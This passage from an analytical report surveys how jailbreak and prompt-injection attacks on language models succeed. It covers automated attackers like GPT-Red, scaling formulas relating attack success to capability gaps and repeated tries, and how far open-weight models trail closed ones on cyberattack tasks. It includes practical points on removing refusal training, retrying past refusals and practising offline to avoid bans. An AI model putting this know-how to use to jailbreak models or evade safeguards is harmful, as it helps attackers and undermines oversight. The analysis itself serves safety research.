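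It is unclear how much of the improvement GPT-Red caused. OpenAI had been training its production models against earlier versions of GPT-Red since GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.3 (its paper and announcement differ on which), so the older model had probably already received some of the same training. GPT-5.6 also differs from its predecessors in many other ways, and OpenAI has not reported results for a GPT-5.6 trained without GPT-Red. OpenAI did check whether the model only looked safer because it refused more or did less, and found no loss of ordinary ability and no rise in unnecessary refusals.

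### The search for jailbreaks

These results all concern prompt injection, so they don't show whether GPT-5.6 would help a user who wants to break into a computer or make a weapon. GPT-Red did practise jailbreaks, earning more reward the closer the target came to a fully harmful answer, but Wallace and colleagues say it had less training on them. It also had less practice with long conversations and with attacks hidden in images. The Next Web reports that it is weak at both and that human testers still catch things it misses.

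OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol performed about as well as GPT-5.5 on a test using multi-turn jailbreaks from the company's own red-teaming. The test excludes the safety classifiers and other defences around the model, where OpenAI concentrated its effort for this release.

To test the whole system, OpenAI ran a separate automated search for universal jailbreaks, which work on many different forbidden requests without being redesigned. The search used more than 700,000 hours of computing on A100 chips or their equivalent, or about 29 days on 1,000 chips. OpenAI then tried the best jailbreak on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 83.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's ability. With the safeguards on, the jailbroken model completed 10.0% of the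 tasks before repairs and none afterward.

That zero, like the 0.05%, measures resistance to an attack that OpenAI already knew about. Outside testers provided a harder check. Four private red-teaming organisations had access from 3 June and worked for more than a month, and before launch OpenAI fixed everything they found. The UK's AISI also tested the system in several rounds, and OpenAI made repairs between them. AISI found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity requests in every round, often within hours. Some allowed long tasks, such as finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them, and appeared not to reduce the model's abilities. OpenAI worked on fixing the specific jailbreaks AISI had reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

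AISI's testers could read the exact wording of OpenAI's policies, follow the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, and see at once how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. A criminal would not have this help, so "within hours" understates how long a real attacker would need. Even so, the repairs before release were far from complete for this kind of attack, since skilled people could quickly find weaknesses that remained after a very large automated search and several rounds of fixes.

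AISI's work on jailbreaks is also the most informative outside test of GPT-5.6. The prompt-injection figures all come from OpenAI's own tests, and TechRepublic noted in August that they still needed independent checking.

OpenAI put more work into the model itself for its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in the company's own set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the Astra system card, OpenAI also retested Astra against jailbreaks from earlier rounds and attacked it with its latest internal attack models. The retests check that old repairs still hold, so only the attacks by OpenAI's own models search for new weaknesses.

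### Other developers

Anthropic and Google DeepMind also train their models against attacks. SC Media reported that Anthropic trained the safety classifiers for Claude Fable 5 partly on the output of its own automated red-teamers. Wallace and colleagues cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) as an example of the common approach of rewarding a model for resisting hostile inputs from people, from general models told to attack, or from real users. They group *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), about Google's Gemini models, with earlier work that relied on such general models or trained attackers on narrow goals in a few settings. They describe OpenAI's contribution as mainly scale. OpenAI competes with both companies, but the computing power it reports for GPT-Red makes this description plausible.

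### Advantages that need no stronger model

Much of GPT-Red's success comes from advantages that don't depend on having the best general model. Attackers can copy some of those advantages with open-weight models.

The developer's advantage that is easiest for attackers to copy is an attacking model that doesn't refuse. Wallace and colleagues used an internal "helpful-only" model as the attacker in several of their experiments. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can often remove its refusal training and get an attacker that also doesn't refuse, with whatever ability that model has.

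Nobody can ban an attacking model that runs on its owner's machine, but to test an attack on a closed model, the owner still has to send it through the developer's service. OpenAI reviews accounts whose activity crosses set risk thresholds and can restrict or ban them, while its own red team can query the same model as often as it likes. An outsider could avoid bans by practising on an open-weight model, but attacks often fail to transfer from one model to another, as the experiment with nine defenders showed.

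A developer can also inspect the internals of the target. GPT-Red sometimes received a full record of what the defender had done, and often the probabilities the defender had assigned to each piece of text. AISI's testers could read the monitor's reasoning. An attacker with an open-weight model has at least this much access, but only to that model. A closed model's internals stay hidden after release, so the developer can keep this advantage even after attackers' models become as capable as its own.

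Open weights don't supply computing power either. Choquette-Choo told MIT Technology Review that training such an attacker is "not a trivial thing that someone could easily do", as quoted by The Next Web. Both the training and the search afterwards are expensive, though a well-funded group could start from a good open-weight model and pay for both. The group would also need realistic scenarios to train the model on. OpenAI made many of GPT-Red's scenarios by converting tasks it already used to train its products, which outsiders don't have.

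The cost of training protects OpenAI only while GPT-Red stays inside the company. Anyone who obtained a copy would get the benefit of that training and would pay only to run the model.

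## How attack success depends on the capability gap

GPT-Red's advantage over GPT-5.5 came from practice, not a stronger base model. The argument for testing with stronger models holds only if general ability also matters, and Panfilov and colleagues have measured how much it does. The first version of their paper, *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (2025), covered more than 500 attacker-target pairs. The February 2026 revision covers more than 600 pairs, with 29 targets, and changes "laws" in the title to the more modest "trends".

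### The experiment

In each pair, the attacking model tried to get the target to comply with 50 harmful requests and had up to 25 tries at each. The attacker imitated a human red-teamer by writing to the target in ordinary language, reading the reply and changing its approach. Models with refusal training often refuse to act as attackers, so the researchers first fine-tuned open-weight attackers to stop refusing.

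The study tested each attacker-target pair on only 50 requests, so each measured success rate is imprecise. If the true rate were 31%, chance alone could easily produce a measured rate anywhere from 18% to 44%. But the study has about twenty attackers per target on average, so the overall pattern is much more certain than any single result.

Panfilov and colleagues measured general ability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering subjects from law to physics. They found that models with higher scores were better attackers, and that attack success fell sharply once the target's score exceeded the attacker's.

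They also found that attack success correlated with high scores on the social-science parts of the exam, such as psychology. They suspect that persuasion matters in these attacks, and urge developers to measure and control how persuasive and manipulative their models are. The correlation is only suggestive, though, because models that do well in one subject tend to do well in the others, and a psychology exam doesn't test whether a model can persuade people.

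Some early models in Meta's Llama family did not fit the pattern, because they resisted attackers far more capable than they were. The most likely reason is heavy refusal training.

### From a gap to a success rate

The study's formula uses the logit, which is a way of rescaling a proportion. To get the logit of a score *p*, divide the share of right answers by the share of wrong ones, which gives the odds, and take the natural logarithm:

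logit(*p*) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

A score of 0.50 has odds of 1 and a logit of 0. A score of 0.80 has odds of 4 and a logit of 1.39, and a score of 0.90 has odds of 9 and a logit of 2.20. The rescaling enlarges differences between scores near the top. Going from 0.98 to 0.99 halves a model's errors and raises its logit by 0.70, while going from 0.50 to 0.51 raises it by only 0.04.

The capability gap *d* is the difference between the two models' logits:

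*d* = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score).

It is positive when the attacker is more capable and negative when the target is. Panfilov and colleagues fitted a straight line for each target, relating *d* to the logit of the attack success rate. The median fit is

logit(success rate) = 1.73*d* − 0.79.

The slope, 1.73, measures how quickly success rises with the attacker's ability. If an attacker's exam odds double, its odds of success rise by a factor of about 3.3. The intercept, −0.79, is the logit of the success rate when the two models are equally capable (*d* = 0), which converts to a success rate of 31%. The same rate would apply to a model attacking a copy of itself.

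For example, a target that scores 0.85 has a logit of 1.73, which happens to equal the slope. An attacker that scores 0.80 has a logit of 1.39, so *d* is about −0.35. The formula gives 1.73 × (−0.35) − 0.79, or about −1.39, which converts to a success rate of 20%. The table repeats the calculation for other attackers.

| Attacker's score | Gap *d* to a target scoring 0.85 | Success rate on the median fit |
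|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | −2.14 | 1% |
| 0.60 | −1.33 | 4% |
| 0.70 | −0.89 | 9% |
| 0.80 | −0.35 | 20% |
| 0.85 | 0 | 31% |
| 0.90 | +0.46 | 50% |
| 0.95 | +1.21 | 79% |

These percentages illustrate the formula and are not forecasts for current models. An attacker that trails the target by five points succeeds about two-thirds as often as one that equals it, so a modest lag lowers an attacker's success without eliminating it. Success falls to 1% only when the attacker is so weak that it gets most of the exam wrong. How far real attackers trail depends on the open-weight lag.

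The same table can describe one product over time. A released model that its developer leaves unchanged keeps its score of 0.85, while the models available to attackers improve. If attackers had a model at 0.80 on release day and later got one at 0.90, their success rate would rise from 20% to 50%. Panfilov and colleagues likewise warn that better open-weight models raise the risk to systems already in use.

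The formula is less useful for estimating how much a developer's own testing reduces an outsider's success. Suppose the developer tests the 0.85 model with an internal model at 0.90, gets it to comply with half of the harmful requests, and completely fixes its behaviour on those. An outsider at 0.80 would have succeeded on 20% of the requests before the repairs. Afterwards, the outsider would succeed on none if the developer had fixed all of that 20%, on 10% if the two sets of successes were unrelated, and on the full 20% if they didn't overlap. The overlap is probably substantial, because some requests are easier to get past a target than others, but success rates alone don't show how large it is.

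### How far the curve can be trusted

MMLU-Pro is a coarse measure, and the best models now score close to its ceiling. If the attacker, the target and the developer's internal model all score about 0.90, every gap is about zero and the formula gives 31% for each pair, even if the models differ greatly in practice. Recent progress has largely been in long agentic tasks, which a multiple-choice exam barely measures.

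The logit makes this worse because it magnifies small errors in scores near the top. For an attacker at 0.90, raising the target's score from 0.95 to 0.96 cuts the predicted success rate from 11% to 8%, and a few badly written questions could account for a one-point difference in score. Researchers would have to fit the curve again to use a newer index of ability, because the numbers 1.73 and −0.79 apply only to MMLU-Pro.

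The models in the study also date from 2025 or earlier. The steepness of the curve may well have changed because developers now train their models against automated attackers on a large scale.

Safety training moves the curve for a given target, as the early Llama models suggest. Suppose, hypothetically, that better training lowers the second number in the formula from −0.79 to −3.79. An equally capable attacker would then succeed 2% of the time, down from 31%. Against a target scoring 0.85, the attacker would need a score of 0.97 to get back to 31%. Safety training can in principle protect a model more than a large lead in ability would, and that protection can last after attackers catch up in ability, as long as they don't find a new way around it.

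An attack's success rate can differ widely between targets of the same generation. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026), a study of AI agents that operate a web browser, reports success rates from earlier work. RL-Hammer, an attacker trained by reinforcement learning, had succeeded 98% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-4o and 26% of the time against Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both targets were leading models of 2024, so a gap in general ability is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

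Specially trained attackers, such as GPT-Red, may also succeed more often than the curve predicts, since it describes general models prompted to attack. But training can make their attacks less varied. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) trained an attacker in three separate runs and measured how much its attacks on the same harmful goal differed from each other. By the twelfth round of training, the attacks succeeded more often than at the start, but the differences among them had shrunk by 37% to 39%. The researchers stopped each run once the loss of variety met a preset criterion, so the size of the drop partly depends on that criterion. A less successful but more varied attacker might therefore find weaknesses that a trained one misses.

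### Evidence from newer models

Two studies from the summer of 2026 tested more recent targets, but neither varied the attacker's ability as Panfilov and colleagues did.

*Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* tested techniques that had scored well in published work, including RL-Hammer's, on newer frontier models. The researchers rebuilt the techniques by hand as fixed templates. None of the 40 attempts worked, though the true success rate could still be as high as about 7%. The models resisted even when the researchers removed almost all of the instructions around them, so the resistance came from the models' own training. However, the templates could not adapt to a target's responses, which was a large part of what made RL-Hammer and the attackers in the Panfilov study effective. The result is good evidence that known techniques become less effective against newer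 models, but weak evidence about what a capable attacker would find by searching for new ones.

*AMT-X* (2026) tested an automated attacker that works through long conversations and found much weaker resistance. It ran 42 attacks against six models and found that no current frontier model was consistently immune. When the researchers repeated the whole test with an identical script, the success rate varied from 66.7% to 78.6%, a difference of five attacks that came from chance alone. That is about as large as the difference between the attackers at 0.80 and 0.85 in the worked example, so a small study could easily miss the effect of a modest capability gap or find an effect that isn't there.

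Success rates also depend on what counts as success. The figures above use *AMT-X*'s strict standard, under which an answer must be complete, real and detailed enough to act on. A more lenient standard gave rates 19 to 33 percentage points higher. The choice of standard would also affect the slope and intercept of a curve like the one Panfilov and colleagues fitted.

### The forecast for human red-teamers

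Panfilov and colleagues forecast that human red-teamers may become ineffective against future models, because people's ability to attack models does not rise with each model generation. In the formula, this means an attacker with a fixed score faces targets whose scores keep rising.

A skilled person with a hypothetical score of 0.90 would succeed on 50% of requests against a target at 0.85. The rate would fall to 31% against a target at 0.90, 11% at 0.95, and 2% at 0.98. Developers who rely on human testers would see fewer successful attacks as their models improved, and might wrongly conclude that the models had become safe against stronger attackers as well.

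This forecast fits fairly well with GPT-Red's wide margin over the human red-teamers in the rerun contest, but poorly with how quickly AISI's testers found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6, even allowing for the testers' privileged access.

The forecast could underestimate human attackers. An exam score is an even poorer measure of attacking skill for a person than for a model, because a good red-teamer may know little physics or law but a great deal about how language models fail. Skilled people also learn from one target to the next and share what they find. They can use AI models themselves, in which case their ability isn't fixed. The forecast is most plausible for someone who works alone, without AI help, and makes only a few attempts.

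### More tries in place of more ability

An attacker with a weaker model can compensate by making more attempts. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu et al., 2026) tested three automated attack methods on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, using 159 harmful requests. After 1,000 attempts per request, success rates ranged from 72% to 100%, depending on the method, the target model and the classifier used to judge the answers.

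The crudest method randomly changes letters and capitalisation in the request, which takes no intelligence. Another uses a small language model trained to write attacks. Against GPT-4.1-mini, the trained model did better on the first try, but the random changes had overtaken it by the fifteenth. After 1,000 tries, the random changes had succeeded on 93% of requests and the trained model on 75%, according to one of the two judges. A ranking of attackers based on one try, or on the 25 used by Panfilov and colleagues, may therefore not hold for someone who can make hundreds.

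More sophisticated attackers can still succeed in fewer tries. Both the random changes and Jailbreak-R1, a model trained to reason about how to attack, reached 95% success against Llama-3.1-8B. The random changes took 484 tries per request, and Jailbreak-R1 took 320, about a third fewer.

Success doesn't grow with tries as quickly as it would if every request were equally hard. Easy requests succeed early, and the hard ones that remain can take hundreds of tries. Feng and colleagues model this by giving each request its own chance of success per try and assuming that these chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. For a large number of tries *N*, the success rate is then approximately

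success after *N* tries = 1 − *C* × *N*^(−*α*),

where *C* and *α* depend on the attacker, the target and the judge. A larger *α* means that extra tries help more. If *α* is 0.4, each doubling of the tries removes about 24% of the remaining failures, and halving the failures takes almost six times as many tries.

This gives a rough estimate of how many extra tries make up for lower ability. In the worked example, the attacker at 0.80 succeeded on 20% of requests within 25 tries, and the equal-strength attacker at 0.85 succeeded on 31%. With *α* at 0.4, the weaker attacker would need about 36 tries to reach 31%, and about 81 to reach the 50% of an attacker at 0.90. With *α* at 0.2, it would need about 52 and 262 tries. Both values of *α* are assumptions, and combining the two studies' formulas ignores that attackers in the Panfilov study learned from failed tries. But the calculation suggests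 that an attacker can make up for a small gap with a modest number of extra tries, and that the number needed for a larger gap depends heavily on *α*.

Developers can underestimate this danger if they test with few tries. A simple way to predict success after 1,000 tries is to measure each request's success rate over the first 100 and assume that it stays the same. This predicts that any request that failed in all 100 tries will never succeed. For the random changes against GPT-4.1-mini, the simple method predicted 77% and Feng and colleagues' formula predicted 89%, while the true figure was 93%. Across all their combinations of attacker, target and judge, the formula's average error was 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12.0 for the simple method.

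How much extra tries help also depends on the strength of the target. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, describe two patterns. In the slower one, the share of requests that have never succeeded shrinks as a power of the number of tries, as in Feng and colleagues' formula. In the faster one, the formula gains an exponential factor:

success after *k* tries = 1 − *C* × *k*^(−*ν*) × e^(−*μk*).

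*ν* has the same role as *α*, and *μ* is the new parameter. When *μ* is above zero, each additional try eventually removes at least a fixed fraction of the remaining failures, so the failures soon run out.

How quickly attack success grows with more tries depends on the requests the target handles most safely. If the target is almost perfectly safe on some requests, it can withstand a very large number of tries on them, and success grows slowly. If the attack is strong enough to create a real chance of failure on every request, the target fails on even the safest ones fairly soon, and success grows quickly. In experiments by Halder and colleagues, attack success grew quickly against a small Llama model but still grew slowly against a stronger OpenAI model, which they call GPT-Turbo-4.5. Two models are too few to establish a rule. If the pattern holds, though, extra tries substitute well for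 ability against weak targets but poorly against strong ones, where an attacker would most need a substitute.

The developer of a closed model can also limit an attacker's attempts more easily than the attacker's ability, because the developer's monitoring has hundreds of chances to detect someone who sends hundreds of versions of the same harmful request.

### Computing power on both sides

Developers can use computing power too, by training a model to resist attacks. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) compared how much attackers and defenders gain from the computing power they use. The study tested two families of open-weight models, Pythia and Qwen2.5, ranging from 7.6 million to about 14 billion parameters. Most of the tasks were simple classifications, such as deciding whether an email is spam, and an attack succeeded if it made the model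 misclassify a text it had previously classified correctly. Another task tested whether models would answer harmful questions.

The attacks search for a short string of text that works when added to the input. They do not depend on a capable attacking model, so the study measures fairly directly what computing power can do by itself. Success rose smoothly as the search ran longer, against both ordinary models and models trained on such attacks.

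Among classifiers with no safety training, larger models were not reliably harder to attack. When the task was judging film reviews, one attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on the spam task, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million.

Howe and colleagues asked how much more computing power an attacker needs to keep the same success rate when the defender doubles the computing power it uses to train against attacks. At every model size they studied, the attacker needed less than double, so the attacker gains if both sides double. If a hypothetical attacker needed 1.5 times the computing power to offset each doubling, then after ten doublings its computing power would have grown about 58-fold, while the defender's would have grown 1,024-fold.

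The attacker's advantage was smaller against larger models. These models needed fewer example attacks to learn to resist them, and they often generalised better to kinds of attack they had not trained on. However, each example took more computing power to train on. If the trend continued, defending a large enough model would eventually take less computing power than attacking it. Today's frontier models are far larger than any in the study, so this may already be true of them, but that inference is very uncertain because it extrapolates from spam filters to AI agents.

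Even where attackers gain from each doubling, they may not be able to afford all the computing power they need. Howe and colleagues count the attacker's computing power per example, while the defender's training protects the model on every input. An attacker who needs thousands of different harmful answers may therefore need thousands of times as much computing power as the study counts. One of the strongest attacks in the study also works by reading the target's internal calculations, which people outside the company cannot do with a closed model.

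## How far open-weight models trail closed ones

An attacker who wants an unmonitored model has to run an open-weight one, so the model's capability depends on how far open-weight models trail closed ones.

Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was the strongest open-weight model at the start of December 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculated its lag on the Progress Index, a combined score from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The model scored 337, and Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score on 1 September, so the lag was 64 days.

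The lag then grew by a day every day, because nobody released a better open-weight model. By 3 December it was 93 days, and the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. A lag measured on the day of an open-weight release is therefore a best case for attackers. If a rival had released a model slightly better than Fable 5.1 on 2 September, attackers would still have had no open-weight model to match it 92 days later.

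Other open-weight models had longer lags on their release days. Raschka gives 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 95 for Kimi K3, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, and 175 for Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, released on 1 December. Attackers currently depend mostly on Chinese developers for access to recent capabilities.

All these lags start from the closed model's public release, so they leave out the internal lead *h*.

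### The Epoch Capabilities Index

No single benchmark can track the lag for years, because models eventually score close to 100% on it. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids this problem by combining 41 benchmarks into one scale, as Epoch AI explains. It uses a method from educational testing for comparing students who took different exams.

Epoch AI's formula for the expected score of a model with capability *C* on a benchmark of difficulty *D* is

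expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*))).

When *C* equals *D*, the expected score is 50%. The slope *α* determines how sharply a benchmark separates models of similar ability. Epoch AI estimates all three quantities together from a large table of scores, so a model gets a high index by doing well on benchmarks that most other models fail. Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150, and measures every other model relative to them.

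The same gap in index points can produce a large difference in scores on one benchmark and a modest one on another. Suppose a model scores 50% on both WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and the ARC-AGI puzzles. A second model 8 points lower on the index would score about 35% on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, and about 16% on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21.

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The average gap in score was 7 points. An open-weight model counted as having caught up if its score was not significantly lower. DeepSeek-V2, for example, caught up with GPT-4 after about 14 months, scoring 125 to GPT-4's 126. At other times there was no lag. Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet,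 until OpenAI released o1-mini.

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed the best models overall by four months and 8 index points. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best model overall had not been significantly better. To allow for uncertainty, it recalculated the index many times on random resamples of the benchmark scores. The difference counted as significant if the open-weight model came out ahead in fewer than 5% of the recalculations.

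That is a lenient rule. If Epoch AI had required the open-weight model's main score to be higher, the average lag would have been six months. The lenient rule gives the earliest date on which attackers might plausibly have an equal model. They probably have one by the date the stricter rule gives.

The gap in points also suggests that four months is a low estimate. Eight points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and OpenAI took eight and a half months to get from one to the other.

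The increase from three months to four is weak evidence that open-weight models fell further behind, since the method changed and four months is well inside the earlier estimate's confidence interval. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that the gap had narrowed to 5 points by 1 September 2026, though that is a single-day figure, not an average.

### Estimates from other tests

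In July 2026, AISI measured the lag in cybersecurity with two kinds of test. One is a set of 70 short tasks that each require a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a program or working out what it does. The other is a set of "cyber ranges", simulated computer networks that a model has to attack from start to finish on its own.

The best open-weight model at the time was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released on 16 June. On the short tasks it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released 131 days earlier. On the ranges it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released 204 days earlier. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, down from the six to ten months it had measured for models released between January and September 2025.

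The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tests models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on cybersecurity, as it had on AISI's short tasks. But CAISI found its overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months old. CAISI had earlier estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, trailed by about eight months. AISI put V4 Pro five months behind on the short tasks, but on one range V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had never been among the best models at cybersecurity.

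In October, Epoch AI published an estimate of the lag based on a version of its index that uses only cybersecurity tests. According to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, matched the score that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

The newest cybersecurity figure comes from AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (8 December 2026), which concludes that the gap has "broadly held". Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Mythos 5 on three new cyber ranges. Moonshot published Kimi's weights 148 days after Anthropic released Mythos 5 to partners on 9 June. On a general index, the same open-weight model was 64 days behind. Moonshot had removed some hacking-related training data from the model, which may explain part of the difference.

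Three other estimates cover coding, research and spatial reasoning. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) tested models on long coding and research tasks and found that Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six. Mozilla estimated a lag of 4.4 months, using METR's measurements of how long a task, in human working time, a model can complete half the time. Closed models' task length was doubling every 5.5 months, so they could handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open-weight models trailed by about seven months on a test of reasoning about photos of half-built furniture.

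| Published | Source | Test | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | ECI, average since January 2023 | 3 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | ECI, average for January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 by the strict rule) |
| 2026 | CAISI | Overall ability, DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | Overall ability, GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | Cybersecurity, GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
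| July 2026 | AISI | Short cyber tasks and cyber ranges | 4 to 7 months |
| August 2026 | Cloutier and colleagues | Long coding and research tasks | 4.8 and 6 months |
| September 2026 | Mozilla | Length of task completed | 4.4 months |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| October 2026 | Barry | Cybersecurity version of the ECI, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka | Progress Index, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2 months at release, 3 a month later |
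| December 2026 | AISI | Three new cyber ranges, Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 months |

### Why the estimates differ

Developers can train their models for public benchmarks, either on very similar tasks or on the questions themselves. They can't do this for private benchmarks, which they have never seen. One estimate is that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones. Epoch AI warns that its own figures may understate the gap, since open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests.

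In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 trailed GPT-5.5 by much more on a private coding benchmark than on a public one. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of real programming problems, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On PortBench, a private CAISI test that involves rewriting programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding, but CAISI found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. The two tests require different skills, so practice on public problems may explain only part of the larger gap on PortBench. The gap between GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 grew much less, from 12 points on the public test to 19 on the private one.

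Easy tests can hide the gap between models. GLM-5.2 and the leading American models all scored between 95% and 100% on three sets of school competition maths problems, so those tests are almost no help in telling which model is ahead. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, also looked similar on older cybersecurity tests, partly because both scored close to the maximum, even though Mythos Preview was much better at writing exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw).

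The choice of index can change the apparent trend. In *Prediction* (June 2026), Dborin extended the trend of one headline index and projected that the lag would reach zero on 3 December 2026, but his average over 18 separate benchmarks had stayed flat at just under five months. On 3 December, Raschka's figure for the lag was 93 days.

Gaps tend to be larger on long tasks, where small differences in reliability compound. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time has a 52% chance of completing 32 steps without an error. At 95% per step, the chance is only 19%, although the two models would look nearly equal on a test of single steps. This may be why GLM-5.2 was four months behind on AISI's short tasks and seven on its ranges. But AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them, and it can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks a particular hacking skill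 or because it loses track of a long plan.

The result also depends on how much help and computing time testers give a model. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex could complete half of the hacking tasks that take a human expert 3.1 hours. When the researchers reran its failures with a budget of 10 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), that task length rose to 10.5 hours. Task length doubles every several months, so this increase represents more months of progress than the whole lag between open and closed models. A comparison is therefore fair only if both models get enough tokens. To check this, AISI repeated its short tasks with 20 times the budget and found the same matches.

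Prompts also affect scores. CAISI's maths scores for GLM-5.2 were 5 to 10% lower without the instructions that Z.ai recommends. AISI did not make the special effort that a determined attacker would to get the best out of open-weight models, and thinks its tests slightly underestimate them.

### Kimi K3 in July 2026

Moonshot released Kimi K3 through its own service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. AISI and CAISI tested it jointly, and their results (CAISI, 2026) show that one model can be only months behind another and still be far less capable.

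One test was ExploitBench, which consists of 41 flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. A model gets partial credit for each stage between triggering a flaw and taking full control of the program. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% and the top American models averaged 76.2%. Kimi K3 did not take full control using any of the 41 flaws, while the most capable models did so with an average of 20.

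The other test was "The Last Ones", a simulated company network with about 20 machines. An attack on it has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most capable American models.

Averages understate what a patient attacker could do. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, and the two best closed models completed it in six and seven. If Kimi K3's true success rate were one in ten, an attacker who could retry undetected would have about a 90% chance of completing the attack at least once in 22 attempts. This would be harder on a real network, because the simulation has no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a way in that was built deliberately.

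General indexes put Kimi K3 much closer to closed models than ExploitBench did. Raschka's 95-day lag put it level with closed models of late April, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5. But GPT-5.5 scored 41% on ExploitBench in CAISI's earlier tests, well above the 32% Kimi K3 scored in the later ones. The two sets of tests are not perfectly comparable, since GLM-5.2 scored 21% in one and 24% in the other. Cloutier and colleagues found that Kimi K3 might outscore Claude Fable 5 on their own set of benchmarks, although they preferred Fable 5 for their daily work.

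The gap was most likely large because closed models had made an unusual jump that spring. AISI counts the gains of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 among the largest it has seen in cybersecurity, and in July no open-weight model had matched them. Kimi K3.1 Pro largely did so within months. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro solved 81% of tasks on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, up from 33.3% for Kimi K3. Moonshot released the two models 14 weeks apart.

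### What open weights give an attacker

The only safeguard that travels with a model's weights is its refusal training, which users can often undo.

Many attackers would not have to do that. In AISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a task, and the testers simply asked again. Kimi K3.1 Pro refused nothing in AISI's December tests. GLM-5.2 refused most requests that stated a malicious purpose, but CAISI found that it never refused in ten long exploit-development tasks that stated no such purpose. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic tested GLM-5.2's successor and got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, using simple techniques that failed against Anthropic's own models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in this finding, but AISI and CAISI, both government institutes,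 found much the same with other open-weight models.

Downloading a model is easier than running it. Kimi K3 has nearly 3 trillion parameters, which need almost 3 terabytes of memory even at one byte each, far more than a home computer has. An attacker can rent servers instead, but that costs money and leaves a payment record. The lag is longer for attackers who want to use a single consumer graphics card. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough to run on one take a year or less to match frontier models.

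The running costs are low. AISI compared each open-weight model with the closed model it had matched, at the prices that the developers advertise:

| Model | Full attempt at a cyber range (100 million tokens) | Average short task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About $85 | $15.17 |
| GLM-5.2 | About $46 | $6.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | About $85 | $12.50 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $1.19 | $0.28 |

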